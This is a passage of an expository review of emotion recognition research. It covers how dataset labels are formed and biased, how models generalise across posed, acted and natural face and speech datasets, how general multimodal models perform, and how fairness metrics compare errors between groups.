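Relabelling knowingly introduces errors, and Chen and Joo warn that it may have legal implications as a form of training on falsified data. Their own method leaves the labels alone and changes the training instead. Inside a network, each image x becomes a list of numbers f(x), from which the network predicts the emotion. The method takes images in threes: i and j have the same action units, and k has different ones. It adds a penalty for each group of three:

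max(0, ‖f(i) − f(j)‖² − ‖f(i) − f(k)‖² + α)

The double bars denote distance, and α is a margin chosen in advance. Suppose i is a smiling man, j a smiling woman and k a man who is not smiling. The penalty is zero only when the smiling man is closer to the smiling woman than to the other man by at least the margin. If his squared distance is 0.9 from the woman and 0.5 from the other man, and α is 0.2, the penalty is 0.6, and training pushes the two smiling faces together. The total loss is the usual penalty for wrong labels plus λ times this one, so a larger λ lets the network depart further from the labels it was given.

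Over five runs with 20,000 ExpW images, the method reduced the average gap between women and men from 5.9 points to 0.6. The best of four existing methods reduced it to 2.9, and one widened it to 7.6. With a smaller network and 8,000 images, the method reduced the gap from 7.9 points to 2.8. Results varied between runs, by about 3.5 points either way for the larger uncorrected network.

The method still depends on OpenFace, whose errors affect which faces the network must treat alike. A small gap between genders also does not prove that the predictions are accurate, because a model that labeled a random 36% of each gender happy would have no gap on average.

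### How several votes become one label

Most teams collect several ratings for each example and reduce them to one label by majority vote. If three of five listeners choose anger for a clip and two choose sadness, the vote labels it "angry", just as it would if all five had agreed. A system that outputs "sad" is then marked wrong, although two listeners chose the same emotion.

If a team keeps only clips on which at least four of the five annotators agree, it removes ambiguous speech from both the training and test data. The test score rises because the hard cases are gone, but people will still speak ambiguously when the system is in use.

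Majority voting reduces random errors, such as a rater clicking the wrong button, but not a bias that raters share, which it can even enlarge. For example, raters choosing between "happy" and "neutral" might each call a faint smile happy 60% of the time on a woman's face and 50% of the time on a man's. If five raters vote independently, the majority will call the woman happy 68% of the time and the man 50%, so the gap grows from 10 points to 18. Adding raters widens the gap further, to about 40 points with 41 raters.

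A team can avoid this by using the shares of the votes as the label. The clip that split three to two would have a "soft" label of 0.6 anger and 0.4 sadness, and the model would be trained to match both numbers. In the smile example, the average soft labels would differ by 10 points, as the raters' votes do.

Chou (2024), in *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition*, compares three ways of handling disagreement among raters. The majority rule keeps a clip only if more than half of the ratings agree, which leaves the least test data of the three. The plurality rule keeps a clip if one emotion has more votes than any other, so a clip with two votes for anger and one each for sadness, fear and disgust is kept. Chou's "all-inclusive rule" keeps every clip and every rating. On four English speech datasets, systems trained under the all-inclusive rule outperformed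 those trained under the other two across various test conditions.

Chou also used the disagreements to find which emotions go together. He counted how often ratings of the same clip combined two emotions, such as sadness and anger, and penalised a system during training for predicting combinations that rarely occurred. This improved results on the largest English dataset, even when the test accepted only one emotion per clip.

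Some disagreement is just carelessness, so keeping every rating preserves some mistakes. But deleting disputed clips discards careless ratings along with those of careful raters who heard something the others missed.

### Models of individual raters

A system can learn to predict each rater's scores separately instead of merging them. Tavernor and Mower Provost built such a system from MSP-Podcast for *More Similar than Dissimilar* (2025). They kept the 1,998 raters who had scored at least 30 clips, which left 134,088 clips. Most of the network is shared across raters, but each rater has separate outputs for arousal and valence.

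The researchers measured agreement with the concordance correlation coefficient:

2 × covariance / [variance of predictions + variance of ratings + (difference in means)²]

The concordance correlation coefficient is 1 if the predictions equal the ratings and about 0 if they are unrelated. Unlike ordinary correlation, it also falls if the predictions are consistently too high or too low. The table compares three ways of predicting the average rating of each clip in MSP-Podcast.

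| Prediction | Arousal | Valence |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the outputs for the raters who scored the clip | 0.658 | 0.647 |
| Average of the outputs for all 1,998 raters | 0.588 | 0.578 |
| One model trained on average ratings | 0.599 | 0.587 |

Modelling individual raters improves the result only when the system knows who rated the clip. When it averages across all raters, it does slightly worse than the conventional model. The average rating used as the correct answer therefore depends partly on which few people scored the clip.

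A system used elsewhere will have to predict ratings by people who never rated MSP-Podcast. Tavernor and Mower Provost matched each new person to a similar known rater. They ran all 1,998 outputs on clips the new person had already rated, picked the output closest to those ratings, and used it to predict the person's other ratings without further training. About 15 to 20 ratings per person were usually enough.

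They tried this on the raters of IEMOCAP, MSP-Improv and MuSE. For arousal, agreement with individual raters was 0.520, 0.415 and 0.367, compared with 0.475, 0.320 and 0.258 for the conventional model. Choosing a known rater at random did worse than the conventional model on all three. Agreement on valence also improved on all three, by smaller amounts. But for valence on IEMOCAP and MSP-Improv, a conventional model given further training on the new dataset did better. The researchers suspect that it memorised which scripted words went with which emotion.

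The matches were fairly stable. Over 30 repetitions with different splits of the data, the system matched each new person to the equivalent of about five to seven different known raters, out of a possible 30.

Even the true average of everyone's ratings can be a poor match for most raters' own judgements. In MuSE, its agreement with individual arousal ratings was only 0.352, slightly below that of the matched outputs.

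Modelling raters individually lets a developer examine them one by one and decide whose judgements the system should follow, a choice that averaging conceals. It does not remove the raters' prejudices. If a rater hears anger too readily in some voices, a good model of that rater will reproduce that error.

### Does an expression have a correct label?

Labels can differ from what performers meant or what other raters saw. A deeper objection is that an expression has no correct emotion label at all. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence on six emotions and concluded that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but not regularly enough for anyone to infer the emotion from the face.

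In a meta-analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants, the face that textbooks assign to an emotion appeared, on average, in 19% of the episodes in which people had that emotion. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 smiled with raised cheeks. The eight who did so in the first study were all interacting with somebody at the time.

An emotion recognition system also has to infer the emotion from the face. This requires knowing, for example, how often people scowl when they are not angry, which most studies do not report. Suppose someone is angry 10% of the time, scowls during 19% of the angry moments, and scowls during 5% of the others because of concentration or bright light. Then 1.9% of all moments are angry scowls and 4.5% are other scowls, so only about 30% of scowls are angry ones. The 10% and 5% figures are invented, but the calculation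 shows that a facial movement can be linked to an emotion and still be a poor sign of it.

Barrett and colleagues add that researchers have no independent measure of emotion against which to check a label. Bodily changes such as heart rate do not reliably distinguish emotions, self-reports depend on people's insight into their own states, and observers can only infer what someone feels. So studies that report "accuracy" measure agreement. In CREMA-D, for example, raters chose the emotion the actor had been told to portray 63.6% of the time.

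Agreement also depends on how researchers ask the question. Of 87 studies of emotion perception in an earlier meta-analysis, 83 had people choose from a short list, as most dataset annotators do. People agree less when they can use their own words, especially about spontaneous faces. Culture also matters. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reports two studies in northern Tanzania that found little evidence of universal emotion perception. A perceived label from online workers in one country may therefore not hold for observers elsewhere.

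Faces carry some information about feelings. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, a study of 45,231 videos of people reacting in North America, Europe and Japan, found 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. Barrett and colleagues argue that facial movements have meaning, but that it varies with the person, the situation and the culture, so a face alone is not enough to tell what someone feels.

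Developers can reply that a system need only predict what observers would perceive. That is enough for an animator who wants a character to look sad, or a company that wants its recorded announcements to sound calm. The reply fails when somebody treats the output as evidence of an inner state, as in lie detection or the diagnosis of depression. An employer who scores video interviews might claim to care only about impressions, but would then be scoring applicants partly on observers' stereotypes.

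Whether a label is biased depends on what it is meant to record. If it is meant to record what people felt, it is biased when it is wrong more often, or in a different direction, for one group than for another. A team can't detect this from labels of intended or perceived emotion, so it needs the participants' own reports of what they felt. These reports are imperfect, and scraped photographs almost never come with them.

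If the label is meant to record an impression, the extra happiness that annotators see in women's faces may accurately reflect how people see women. The label is statistically biased only if the raters differ from the people whose impressions matter, for example because they are all students at one university. Whether a system should reproduce a stereotype that its users share is a question of fairness, which collecting more ratings cannot answer.

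Chen and Joo's standard is that equal movements should get equal labels. It avoids the problem of hidden feelings and withstands much of Barrett and colleagues' criticism, because two faces with the same movements can deserve the same label even if nobody knows what the movements mean. But a system that meets this standard can still be less accurate for one group than another. If women smile out of politeness more often than men do, the same smile is weaker evidence of happiness on a woman's face than on a man's, and a system that labels both smiles happy will be wrong about women more often.

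## Why models fail on data collected another way

A model that matches the labels of one dataset almost perfectly can do badly on another, even when both use the same list of emotions. Researchers measure this with a cross-dataset test, training a model on one dataset and running it on others. The model's fragility is its score on unseen examples from the training dataset minus its average score on the other datasets.

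Many of these tests use the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. For anger, precision is the share of faces the model classifies as angry that are labeled "angry". Recall is the share of faces labeled "angry" that the model classifies as angry.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a dataset has 100 angry faces and the model labels 150 faces angry, 60 of them correctly, its precision is 0.4, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 is 0.48. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all emotions, with disgust counting as much as happiness, so a model cannot score well just by labeling most faces happy.

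### What changes from one dataset to the next

The pictures or sounds themselves may differ. Most teams that photograph actors keep the background and lighting constant, while scraped photographs show tilted, shadowed and half-hidden faces. Resolution ranges from 48 by 48 pixels in FER2013 to 2,835 by 3,543 in FACES, a set of posed portraits. Speech datasets differ in their words as well as their microphones. CREMA-D's actors repeat 12 sentences, so a model trained on their recordings cannot learn that some words usually go with sadness. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026) points out that speech datasets vary in how clearly the words alone reveal the emotion, and that researchers have rarely measured this.

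Emotions may also be more or less common in the new data. Suppose a faint smile is twice as likely on a happy face as on a neutral one. Happy faces outnumber neutral ones by 1.8 to 1 in AffectNet, so the odds that a face with this smile is happy rather than neutral are 2 × 1.8, or 3.6 to 1. For a driver who looks neutral 90% of the time and happy 5%, the odds are 2 × 5/90, or 1 to 9. A model trained on AffectNet will keep labeling such faces happy. A developer who knows the new frequencies can correct the odds, but only if each expression looks the same in both settings.

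Labels can also mean different things in different datasets. The test plan of *VoxEmo* (2026), a benchmark for language models that accept speech, includes CREMA-D, labeled with the emotion the actor intended, and MSP-Podcast, labeled with the emotion listeners perceived. A model that has learned to predict one kind of label well will lose points on the other wherever listeners hear an emotion the actor did not intend. The lists of labels differ too. MSP-Podcast has eight emotions, but the benchmark's version of IEMOCAP has only four, so a model trained on those four can never answer "disgusted".

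Finally, a model can learn cues that exist in only one studio. If a team films all its angry scenes under a brighter lamp than the rest, brightness predicts anger in that dataset but not in others. The black hats that all the children wear in DDCF, a set of posed faces, do not predict emotion, because they appear with every expression.

Models can also learn to rely on the voices of particular actors. In *Distilled HuBERT for Mobile Speech Emotion Recognition*, Ismail (2025) trained a small model on IEMOCAP to recognise anger, happiness, sadness and neutral speech. Tested on actors who were not in its training data, the model was right 61.6% of the time, averaged over the four emotions. Another version, for which the clips were split at random so that the same actors could appear in both training and test data, reached 76.4%. That version also had more training data, so familiar voices may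 not explain the whole difference.

### Training on one face dataset and testing on 23 others

Gaya-Morey and colleagues trained two image-recognition networks, Swin Transformer and ConvNeXt, on each of their 24 face datasets. They trained each network five times per dataset, using different splits of the images, and tested all 240 resulting models on all 24 datasets, for 5,760 evaluations.

Before training, the team made the datasets more alike. Software rotated each face until the eyes were level, cropped it, resized it to 224 by 224 pixels and removed the colour. The team discarded faces in full profile and gave rare emotions more weight in training. When a dataset lacked an emotion, they left that emotion out of the tests for models trained on that dataset. The table shows F1 scores for 14 of the datasets, with dataset sizes from before this cleaning.

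| Training dataset | Material | Size | F1 on itself | Average F1 on the others | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RaFD | Posed | 8,040 images | 0.98 | 0.45 | −0.53 |
| FACES | Posed | 2,052 images | 0.97 | 0.37 | −0.60 |
| CK+ | Mostly posed | 593 videos | 0.94 | 0.41 | −0.52 |
| KDEF | Posed | 4,900 images | 0.90 | 0.46 | −0.44 |
| RAF-DB | Flickr | About 15,000 images | 0.76 | 0.46 | −0.30 |
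| FER2013 | Web search | 35,887 images | 0.68 | 0.50 | −0.18 |
| NHFI | Web search | 5,558 images | 0.62 | 0.48 | −0.15 |
| AffectNet | Web search | 440,000 images | 0.56 | 0.61 | +0.05 |
| ExpW | Web search | 91,793 images | 0.49 | 0.48 | −0.01 |
| SFEW | Film stills | 700 images | 0.47 | 0.28 | −0.19 |
| EmoReact | Children reacting to videos | 1,102 videos | 0.48 | 0.10 | −0.38 |
| LIRIS-CSE | Children reacting to videos | 208 videos | 0.43 | 0.19 | −0.24 |
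| BioVidEmo | Adults reacting to videos | 430 videos | 0.36 | 0.20 | −0.16 |
| ElderReact | Older people reacting to videos | 1,323 videos | 0.22 | 0.17 | −0.06 |

Scores fall most for models trained on posed datasets, but those models' scores on the datasets they were trained on may be too high. RaFD has 120 images of each person on average, and Gaya-Morey and colleagues took two frames of the same expression from each CK+ video. They do not mention keeping all of one person's images in either the training set or the test set. If they split the images at random, a model could score well on RaFD partly by recognising people it had already seen. That would exaggerate the fall but would not affect the 0.45 on other datasets.

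The difference between the two scores is also a crude measure of fragility. Models trained on ElderReact did badly everywhere, but it looks like one of the least fragile datasets because their score fell by only 0.06.

### How a score can rise on unfamiliar data

AffectNet's models did better on other datasets than on AffectNet itself. This is possible because some datasets are harder than others. Suppose a model gets 95% of clear faces right and 45% of ambiguous ones. If one in five faces in its own dataset is clear, it scores 55% there. On a posed dataset where nine in ten faces are clear, it scores 90%.

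AffectNet is a hard test, partly because its two annotators often disagreed and no model can reliably predict whose judgment a label reflects. Posed expressions are usually clearer, and 13 of the 24 datasets consist of them.

A fairer comparison keeps the test dataset the same and changes the training data. Gaya-Morey and colleagues do this by dividing an outside model's score by the score of models trained on the test dataset itself:

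paired similarity = F1 of the outside model / F1 of the dataset's own models

AffectNet's models scored above 0.90 on this measure for six posed datasets, including RaFD. RaFD's own models have an F1 of 0.98, so AffectNet's models must have an F1 of at least 0.88 there. Training on AffectNet instead of RaFD therefore lowers F1 by at most 0.10 on RaFD's portraits and raises it by about 0.16 on average elsewhere. On MMI, a laboratory dataset, and FE-Test, a small set of web pictures, AffectNet's models outperformed the models trained on those datasets.

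Models trained on posed faces can also do well on some other datasets. Those trained on KDEF scored above 0.90 on the same measure for RaFD and WSEFEP, two other sets of posed portraits. They have learned to recognize one style of expression, and they do badly on average because most of the other datasets differ from KDEF in expression, image quality or the age of the people.

### Dataset size or collection method

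Gaya-Morey and colleagues advise developers to prioritize dataset size over label quality, because models trained on AffectNet and FER2013 ranked first and second when tested on other datasets. But the largest datasets are all scraped from the internet, so this ranking cannot separate the effect of size from that of collection method.

Rough comparisons between datasets of similar size suggest that scraped images bring little or no advantage over posed ones. Models trained on NHFI (5,558 web photographs) score 0.48 on average on other datasets, and models trained on KDEF (4,900 posed photographs) score 0.46. Among the smallest datasets the order is reversed, with 0.37 for WSEFEP (210 posed portraits) and 0.34 for FE-Test (210 web pictures).

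More images do not always help either. ExpW is over 16 times as large as NHFI, but its average score is the same. AffectNet probably has variety as well as size, since its images come from searches in several languages.

These comparisons are only suggestive. The web datasets may share some photographs, which would raise the scores of models trained on one and tested on another, and the large number of posed test sets favours models trained on posed faces. A cleaner experiment would compare models trained on KDEF with models trained on random samples of about 5,000 AffectNet images.

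### Why the spontaneous datasets came last

The four datasets of spontaneous expressions are ElderReact, EmoReact, LIRIS-CSE and BioVidEmo. Gaya-Morey and colleagues conclude from the low scores on these datasets that spontaneous expressions are harder to recognise and unsuitable for recognition from still images. They also give a simpler explanation, that all four datasets consist of videos while the networks need still images.

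For ElderReact, EmoReact and LIRIS-CSE, the team took five evenly spaced frames from each clip and gave each the clip's label. If a child looks surprised for one second of a five-second clip, about four of the five frames will be labelled "surprised" but show another expression. For CK+, which also consists of videos, the team took one neutral frame and two that showed the target expression. Models trained on CK+ scored 0.94 on that dataset, so training images taken from video are not necessarily poor.

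The spontaneous datasets also differ in the people they show. LIRIS-CSE shows 12 children, EmoReact 63 children and ElderReact 46 older people, while most of the other datasets show younger adults. In BioVidEmo, the participants wore electrode caps. The low scores could come from any of these differences, the small number of clips or the spontaneity of the expressions.

The model trained on EmoReact scored 0.10 on other datasets, which suggests that training failed altogether. EmoReact has only four of the benchmark's emotions. If a test set has equal numbers of each, a model that gives the same answer for every face has an F1 of 0.4 for that emotion and 0 for the other three, an average of 0.10. The score is therefore weak evidence of how readable the children's faces were.

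Krumhuber and colleagues' study is better evidence that spontaneity itself matters, because the commercial software they tested analysed whole clips and still did much worse on spontaneous faces than on posed ones.

### An actor, some readers and some annoyed callers

Speech researchers ran into the same problem more than 20 years ago. Batliner, Fischer and colleagues (2003) wanted an automatic telephone service to detect when a caller was getting angry and transfer the call to a person. In *How to find trouble in communication*, they compared three kinds of German speech, all about scheduling appointments.

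For the acted speech, one experienced speaker recorded 1,240 neutral turns and 96 angry ones, imagining for the angry turns that the system was malfunctioning. For the read speech, 19 mostly untrained people each read 50 neutral and 50 angry sentences. For the third kind, 24 people talked to what they believed was a computer. A hidden operator controlled its replies and sent irritating messages on a fixed schedule, whatever the caller proposed. One person called the system a "snore-bag" after being told again that an appointment at four in the morning was impossible.

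The researchers classified every word from its pitch, loudness, duration and surrounding pauses.

| | Actor | Readers | Simulated dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 1 | 19 | 24 |
| Words | 10,316 | 13,053 | 28,649 |
| Words classified correctly | 95.4% | 77.4% | 73.2% |
| Correct if the classifier always chose the more common class | 93.9% | 55.6% | 54.7% |
| Average accuracy over the two classes | 93.6% | 76.8% | 73.0% |

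Batliner and colleagues concluded that a speaker's melody and rhythm become a less reliable sign of emotion as the situation becomes more realistic. The 95.4% accuracy on the actor's speech is only slightly better than labelling every word neutral, which would score 94%, but the average accuracy over the two classes ranks the situations in the same order.

Most of the drop in scores, however, comes between the actor and the readers, who were also performing. From reading to simulated dialogue, scores drop only about four points. Batliner and colleagues attribute the readers' lower scores to differences between speakers and to lack of experience. Recordings of one trained actor are easy to classify, and much of the apparent effect of realism may come from having more speakers.

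The task also changed. For the actor and the readers, the classifier had to find words from angry sentences, but in the dialogues it had to find words spoken in an unusual way, for example with very clear articulation or strong emphasis. The researchers trained and tested within each kind of speech, so the figures show how hard each kind was to classify, but not how well a model trained on the actor would have worked on the callers' speech.

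*Recognition of emotion in a realistic dialogue scenario* (Huber, Batliner and colleagues, 2000), an earlier report from the same project, gives results for speakers who were not in the model's training data. The model classified sentences as angry or neutral with about 87% accuracy for acted speech and 66% for simulated dialogue. Accuracy on the dialogues was 72% when the training data included the same speakers.

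Huber and colleagues attribute the gap to the speakers' goals. An actor has to sound angry and can use only the voice, while a caller wants an appointment and can swear, rephrase or repeat the request in an ordinary tone. In the 2003 study, callers never repeated themselves while the system was working properly, but often did once it began to misunderstand them. Batliner and colleagues therefore proposed detecting any sign of trouble in a conversation, such as repetition, instead of anger in the voice.

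### Scripted and improvised acting in IEMOCAP

A simple division into acted and natural speech is not enough, because a model's accuracy can also differ between kinds of acted speech. In the IEMOCAP dataset, the same actors perform both scripted and improvised dialogues. Mangalam and Guha (2017), in *Learning Spontaneity to Improve Emotion Recognition in Speech*, trained a classifier on both kinds together to recognise anger, joy, sadness and neutral speech. It classified 73.0% of the improvised clips correctly, but only 56.8% of the scripted ones. A second type of classifier scored 66.0% on the improvised clips and 62.1% on the scripted ones, and a neural network from an earlier study scored 62.1% and 53.2%.

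Mangalam and Guha call the improvised speech spontaneous and conclude that emotion is easier to detect in spontaneous speech. This does not follow, because the improvising speakers were also acting. A more likely explanation is that actors express an emotion more clearly when they can choose words that fit it. The two halves may also contain different mixes of emotions, which would affect the percentages.

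In the second, more informative experiment, a system first classified each clip as scripted or improvised, then applied an emotion classifier trained only on that kind of speech. The first step was 93% accurate when the system was given ten consecutive utterances. Emotion recognition accuracy rose from 56.8% to 64.2% on scripted clips, but only from 73.0% to 74.0% on improvised ones. The same actors made both kinds of recording, so unfamiliar speakers cannot explain the gain. The same emotion apparently sounds somewhat different when an actor reads lines than when the actor improvises.

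Recognition of anger improved most, from 69.2% to 80.2%. Mangalam and Guha suggest that anger may be harder to fake than sadness, but actors performed every angry clip in IEMOCAP.

### The "theatricality gap"

Ismail calls the difference between IEMOCAP's conversations and CREMA-D's acted sentences the "theatricality gap". Adding 4,900 CREMA-D clips to the training data raised the F1 score for neutral speech in IEMOCAP from 0.512 to 0.566, but lowered it for sadness from 0.647 to 0.618. Ismail attributes the drop to sadness being intense in CREMA-D and quiet in IEMOCAP, so the model began to mistake quiet sadness for neutral speech.

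This is plausible, but Ismail did not measure how theatrical either dataset sounds. The fall for sadness could also be chance, because it is smaller than the standard deviation across the five rounds of testing, which was 0.044 before the new clips and 0.034 after. Average accuracy over the four emotions barely changed, from 61.6% to 61.4%.

The model trained on shuffled IEMOCAP clips did much worse on RAVDESS, where actors speak set sentences. It recognised 99% of the angry clips, 55% of the neutral ones and 27% of the sad ones. Its average over the four emotions was 45.57%, which implies that it recognised only about 1% of the happy clips. It labelled most of those as angry. Ismail takes this as a sign that the model still detects arousal, but answering "angry" to nearly every energetic voice would by itself produce a high score on the angry clips.

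This model scored 31 points lower on RAVDESS than the 76.4% it reached on IEMOCAP, and 16 points lower than the 61.6% for unfamiliar actors. About half of the 31-point drop may therefore come from the easier test on IEMOCAP.

Other acted datasets transfer better to each other. *M4SER* (2025) describes a system that combines the voice with a transcript. After training on MELD, a collection of television dialogue, it averaged 75.9% over the same four emotions in IEMOCAP. The developers used 30% of IEMOCAP to tune the system, so the dataset was not entirely new to it. Both datasets also consist of acted conversation, so this tests the system on new actors and recording conditions more than on natural speech.

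One study found little difference between training on acted speech and training on natural speech. In *Analysis of Emotion Annotation Strength Improves Generalization in Speech Emotion Recognition Models*, Palotti, Narula and colleagues trained one model on two acted datasets, CREMA-D and RAVDESS, and another on two sets of internet videos, Aff-Wild2 and CMU-MOSEI. They tested both models on both kinds of material. On the internet videos, the model trained on acted speech had a weighted F1 of 89.9% and the one trained on videos had 89.7%. On acted speech, they scored 77.7% and 76.1%, respectively.

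These scores are high because the models made a separate yes-or-no prediction for each emotion, and the correct answer is usually no. If fear occurs in 10% of clips, a model that always predicts "no" is right 90% of the time. Palotti and colleagues also report the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for such a model and 1 for a perfect one. It was between 0.11 and 0.17 in these four tests, and in three of them the margin of error included zero. The two models performed about the same, but neither had learned much, so any gap between them would have been hard to detect.

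### Emotion in podcasts

Training and testing systems on natural speech shows more directly how they cope with it. *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions* (Naini, Goncalves et al., 2025) describes a competition that used MSP-Podcast. According to *MATER* (2025), one of the entries, teams received 84,260 training clips from 2,112 speakers and another 31,961 clips for development. The test set had 3,200 clips, divided equally among eight emotions, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Neutral and happy speech dominate the training data, so the emotion frequencies deliberately differed between training and test.

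*MEDUSA* (Chatzichristodoulou, Kosmopoulou and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning entry, which combined 14 models, most of them using both the sound and an automatic transcript. The system reached 43.2% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.432, compared with 0.472 on test clips the team had set aside from its own data. The score fell by 0.04 even between two samples of the same podcast collection. The team trained on the raters' individual votes, including those for about 20,000 clips on which raters had not agreed. Replacing the votes with single labels lowered the F1 of four of the models by 8% on average.

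A score of 43% is low for a product but not obviously poor for the task. Listeners in CREMA-D, choosing from only six emotions, identified the one the actor intended from the voice 40.9% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the podcast labels record what raters heard rather than what speakers intended, but they suggest that much emotional speech is ambiguous. According to *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* (2025), the challenge excluded the most ambiguous clips, those without a majority emotion, from its test.

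Systems are improving on natural speech. That paper describes the system that won the competition's other task, predicting arousal, valence and dominance. The system's average concordance with the raters was 0.608, while no team in the previous challenge had passed 0.533.

The October 2026 study *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?* changed the language but kept the type of recording nearly the same. Halmai and Gosztolya trained a model on 104 hours of English from MSP-Podcast and tested it on BIIC-Podcast, a Taiwanese Mandarin collection built and rated in much the same way. On the development data, most of its scores were only 0.05 to 0.1 below those of a model trained on 102 hours of Mandarin.

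They then gave the English model small amounts of Mandarin for further training. The table shows concordance on the test set.

| | Mandarin only, 102 hours | English model plus Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Arousal | 0.554 | 0.548 (10 hours) |
| Valence | 0.271 | 0.274 (20 hours) |
| Dominance | 0.087 | 0.112 (10 hours) |

The English model matched the Mandarin model on arousal using about a tenth of the Mandarin data. It needed twice as much for valence, which even the Mandarin model predicted poorly. A model can therefore still work in another language if the recordings and the rating procedure match. The study did not include acted speech, so it does not show whether a few hours of natural recordings would fix a model trained on actors.

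### General multimodal models on posed and natural faces

Large multimodal models accept images, sound or video along with text, and are not built specifically for emotion recognition. Because they learn from far more varied material than any emotion dataset contains, they might be expected to rely less on patterns specific to one studio. *Learning Transferable Facial Emotion Representations from Large-Scale Semantically Rich Captions* (2025) reports how two such models performed on face datasets without special training. The percentages are accuracy averaged over the emotions.

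| Dataset | Material | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| CK+ | Mostly posed | 75.1% | 61.1% |
| JAFFE | Posed | 62.5% | not reported |
| RAF-DB | Flickr | 68.3% | 69.0% |
| SFEW | Film stills | 48.5% | 50.1% |
| AffectNet, eight labels | Web search | 46.4% | 42.8% |

Models do not consistently do better on posed faces. Gemini did better on CK+ than on RAF-DB, while GPT-4V did worse. Both did poorly on SFEW and AffectNet, but SFEW consists of acted film scenes, so spontaneous expressions cannot explain the low scores there.

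This evidence suggests that the accuracy gap between posed and scraped faces is much smaller for general models than for networks trained on a single posed dataset. This is partly because general models are less accurate on posed faces. Gemini's 75% on CK+ is far below what specialised networks reach after training on CK+, so its accuracy has less room to fall on scraped faces.

Newer models do not always do better. *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and three models with downloadable weights were right more than 60% of the time across a set of face datasets, while GPT-4o and GPT-5 stayed below 25%. Most of the OpenAI models' errors came from blurry faces, where they could not find enough detail to judge. These errors would not show up on sharp studio portraits.

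Posed expressions can also be hard for models to recognize when the labels are less familiar. *Chehre* (2026) tested models on 2,111 videos of expressions people made in response to emoji. All the models had low accuracy, though Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, slightly ahead of the newer GPT-5.6-Terra. GPT-5.6-Terra was tested with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, so its score may understate what it can do. The developers of both models have since released stronger ones.

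None of these tests shows whether general models can recognize spontaneous expressions. More than a third of the RAF-DB images and nearly half of the AffectNet images that Khan and Stinson audited were posed. A model could do equally well on CK+ and RAF-DB because it recognizes posed expressions equally well in both.

General models may also have been trained on the test material. *VoxEmo* compares two speech models, Qwen2-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3, on CREMA-D, IEMOCAP, MELD and MSP-Podcast, and confirms that the models' published training data includes IEMOCAP and MELD. A good score on those two datasets could therefore reflect memorization. A convincing test would need new recordings, made after the models' training ended, of the same people both performing emotions and expressing them spontaneously.

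## How skewed data leads to unequal errors

Accuracy on a test set is an average over everyone in it, so it can hide large differences between groups. A model that recognises 71% of the angry faces in a test might recognise 80% of the angry men and 50% of the angry women. Men make up 72% of the angry faces in AffectNet, so a model trained on it could easily develop a similar gap.

### Comparing a model's errors across groups

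Suppose a developer tests a model on 100 men and 100 women, and annotators have labelled every face either angry or happy.

| | Labelled angry | Correctly predicted angry | Labelled happy | Correctly predicted happy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 50 | 40 | 50 | 45 |
| Women | 20 | 10 | 80 | 76 |

One way to judge fairness is to compare recall between groups. For anger, recall is 80% for men (40 of 50 faces) and 50% for women (10 of 20), a gap of 30 points. For happiness, it is 90% for men and 95% for women. Researchers call equal recall across groups "equal opportunity". A stricter standard, "equalised odds", also requires the model to make false alarms equally often in every group.

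Another standard, demographic parity, requires the model to predict each emotion equally often for every group, whatever the labels are. This model predicts anger for 45 men (40 angry ones and 5 happy ones) and 14 women, a gap of 31 points. But a perfect model would predict anger for 50 men and 20 women, a gap of 30 points, so a parity gap may only reflect who is in the test set. In *Biased Heritage*, Dominguez-Catena and colleagues avoid this problem by giving every labelled emotion the same weight in every group. The rate of anger predictions is then 45% for men (the average of 80% and 10%) and 27.5% for women (the average of 50% and 5%), a gap of 17.5 points, while a perfect model would have no gap.

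A third comparison is how often an "angry" prediction is wrong. Of the 45 men the model calls angry, 5 (11%) are happy, compared with 4 of the 14 women (29%). The prediction is less reliable for women, even though the model mistakes 10% of happy men for angry and only 5% of happy women. The test includes so few angry women that a small number of errors makes up a large share of the "angry" predictions for women.

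### Training on deliberately skewed data

Dominguez-Catena and colleagues studied which kinds of dataset bias carry over into a model's predictions. They made skewed versions of a single dataset, AffectNet, and trained a network on each, because existing datasets differ in too many ways at once for a comparison between them to answer the question.

They first discarded images to make two balanced datasets, one with equal numbers of men and women for each emotion and one with equal numbers from five racial groups for each emotion. AffectNet has too few Indian and Southeast Asian faces to include those groups. They then removed more images to introduce bias in steps. All gender versions had about 117,000 images, all race versions had about 15,000, and the mix of emotions stayed the same throughout, so neither size nor emotion balance could explain differences between versions for the same attribute.

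The bias followed one of three patterns. In the first, which was purely representational, the researchers changed the share of women, or of white people, by the same amount in every emotion. In the second, they changed it only among happy faces. In the third, they changed it in opposite directions among angry and sad faces, so that at one extreme all the angry faces were men's and all the sad ones were women's. Each pattern had 11 steps, from none of a group to only that group, so the three patterns and two attributes gave 66 datasets. The researchers ran the procedure three times, which produced 198 trained networks. They tested each network on AffectNet's test set of 3,488 images.

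One study used rank correlation to check whether the more biased datasets also produced the more biased models. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Cramér's V, which measures how strongly group and emotion are linked in a dataset, had a correlation above 0.53 with all seven measures of model bias. The highest was 0.70, with demographic parity. Stereotypical bias usually affected the models more when it involved two emotions than when it involved only happiness, although the two-emotion datasets had a lower Cramér's V. A developer who relies on V alone could therefore underestimate how much a dataset will bias a model.

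Representational bias barely correlated with model bias across all the experiments (the absolute correlation was below 0.15 on every measure). However, this comparison included the datasets with stereotypical bias, whose effects could easily hide weaker ones. Among the datasets with representational bias alone, the correlation reached 0.83 for overall disparity, which compares each group's recall with that of the best-recognised group, and was above 0.67 for both versions of equalised odds.

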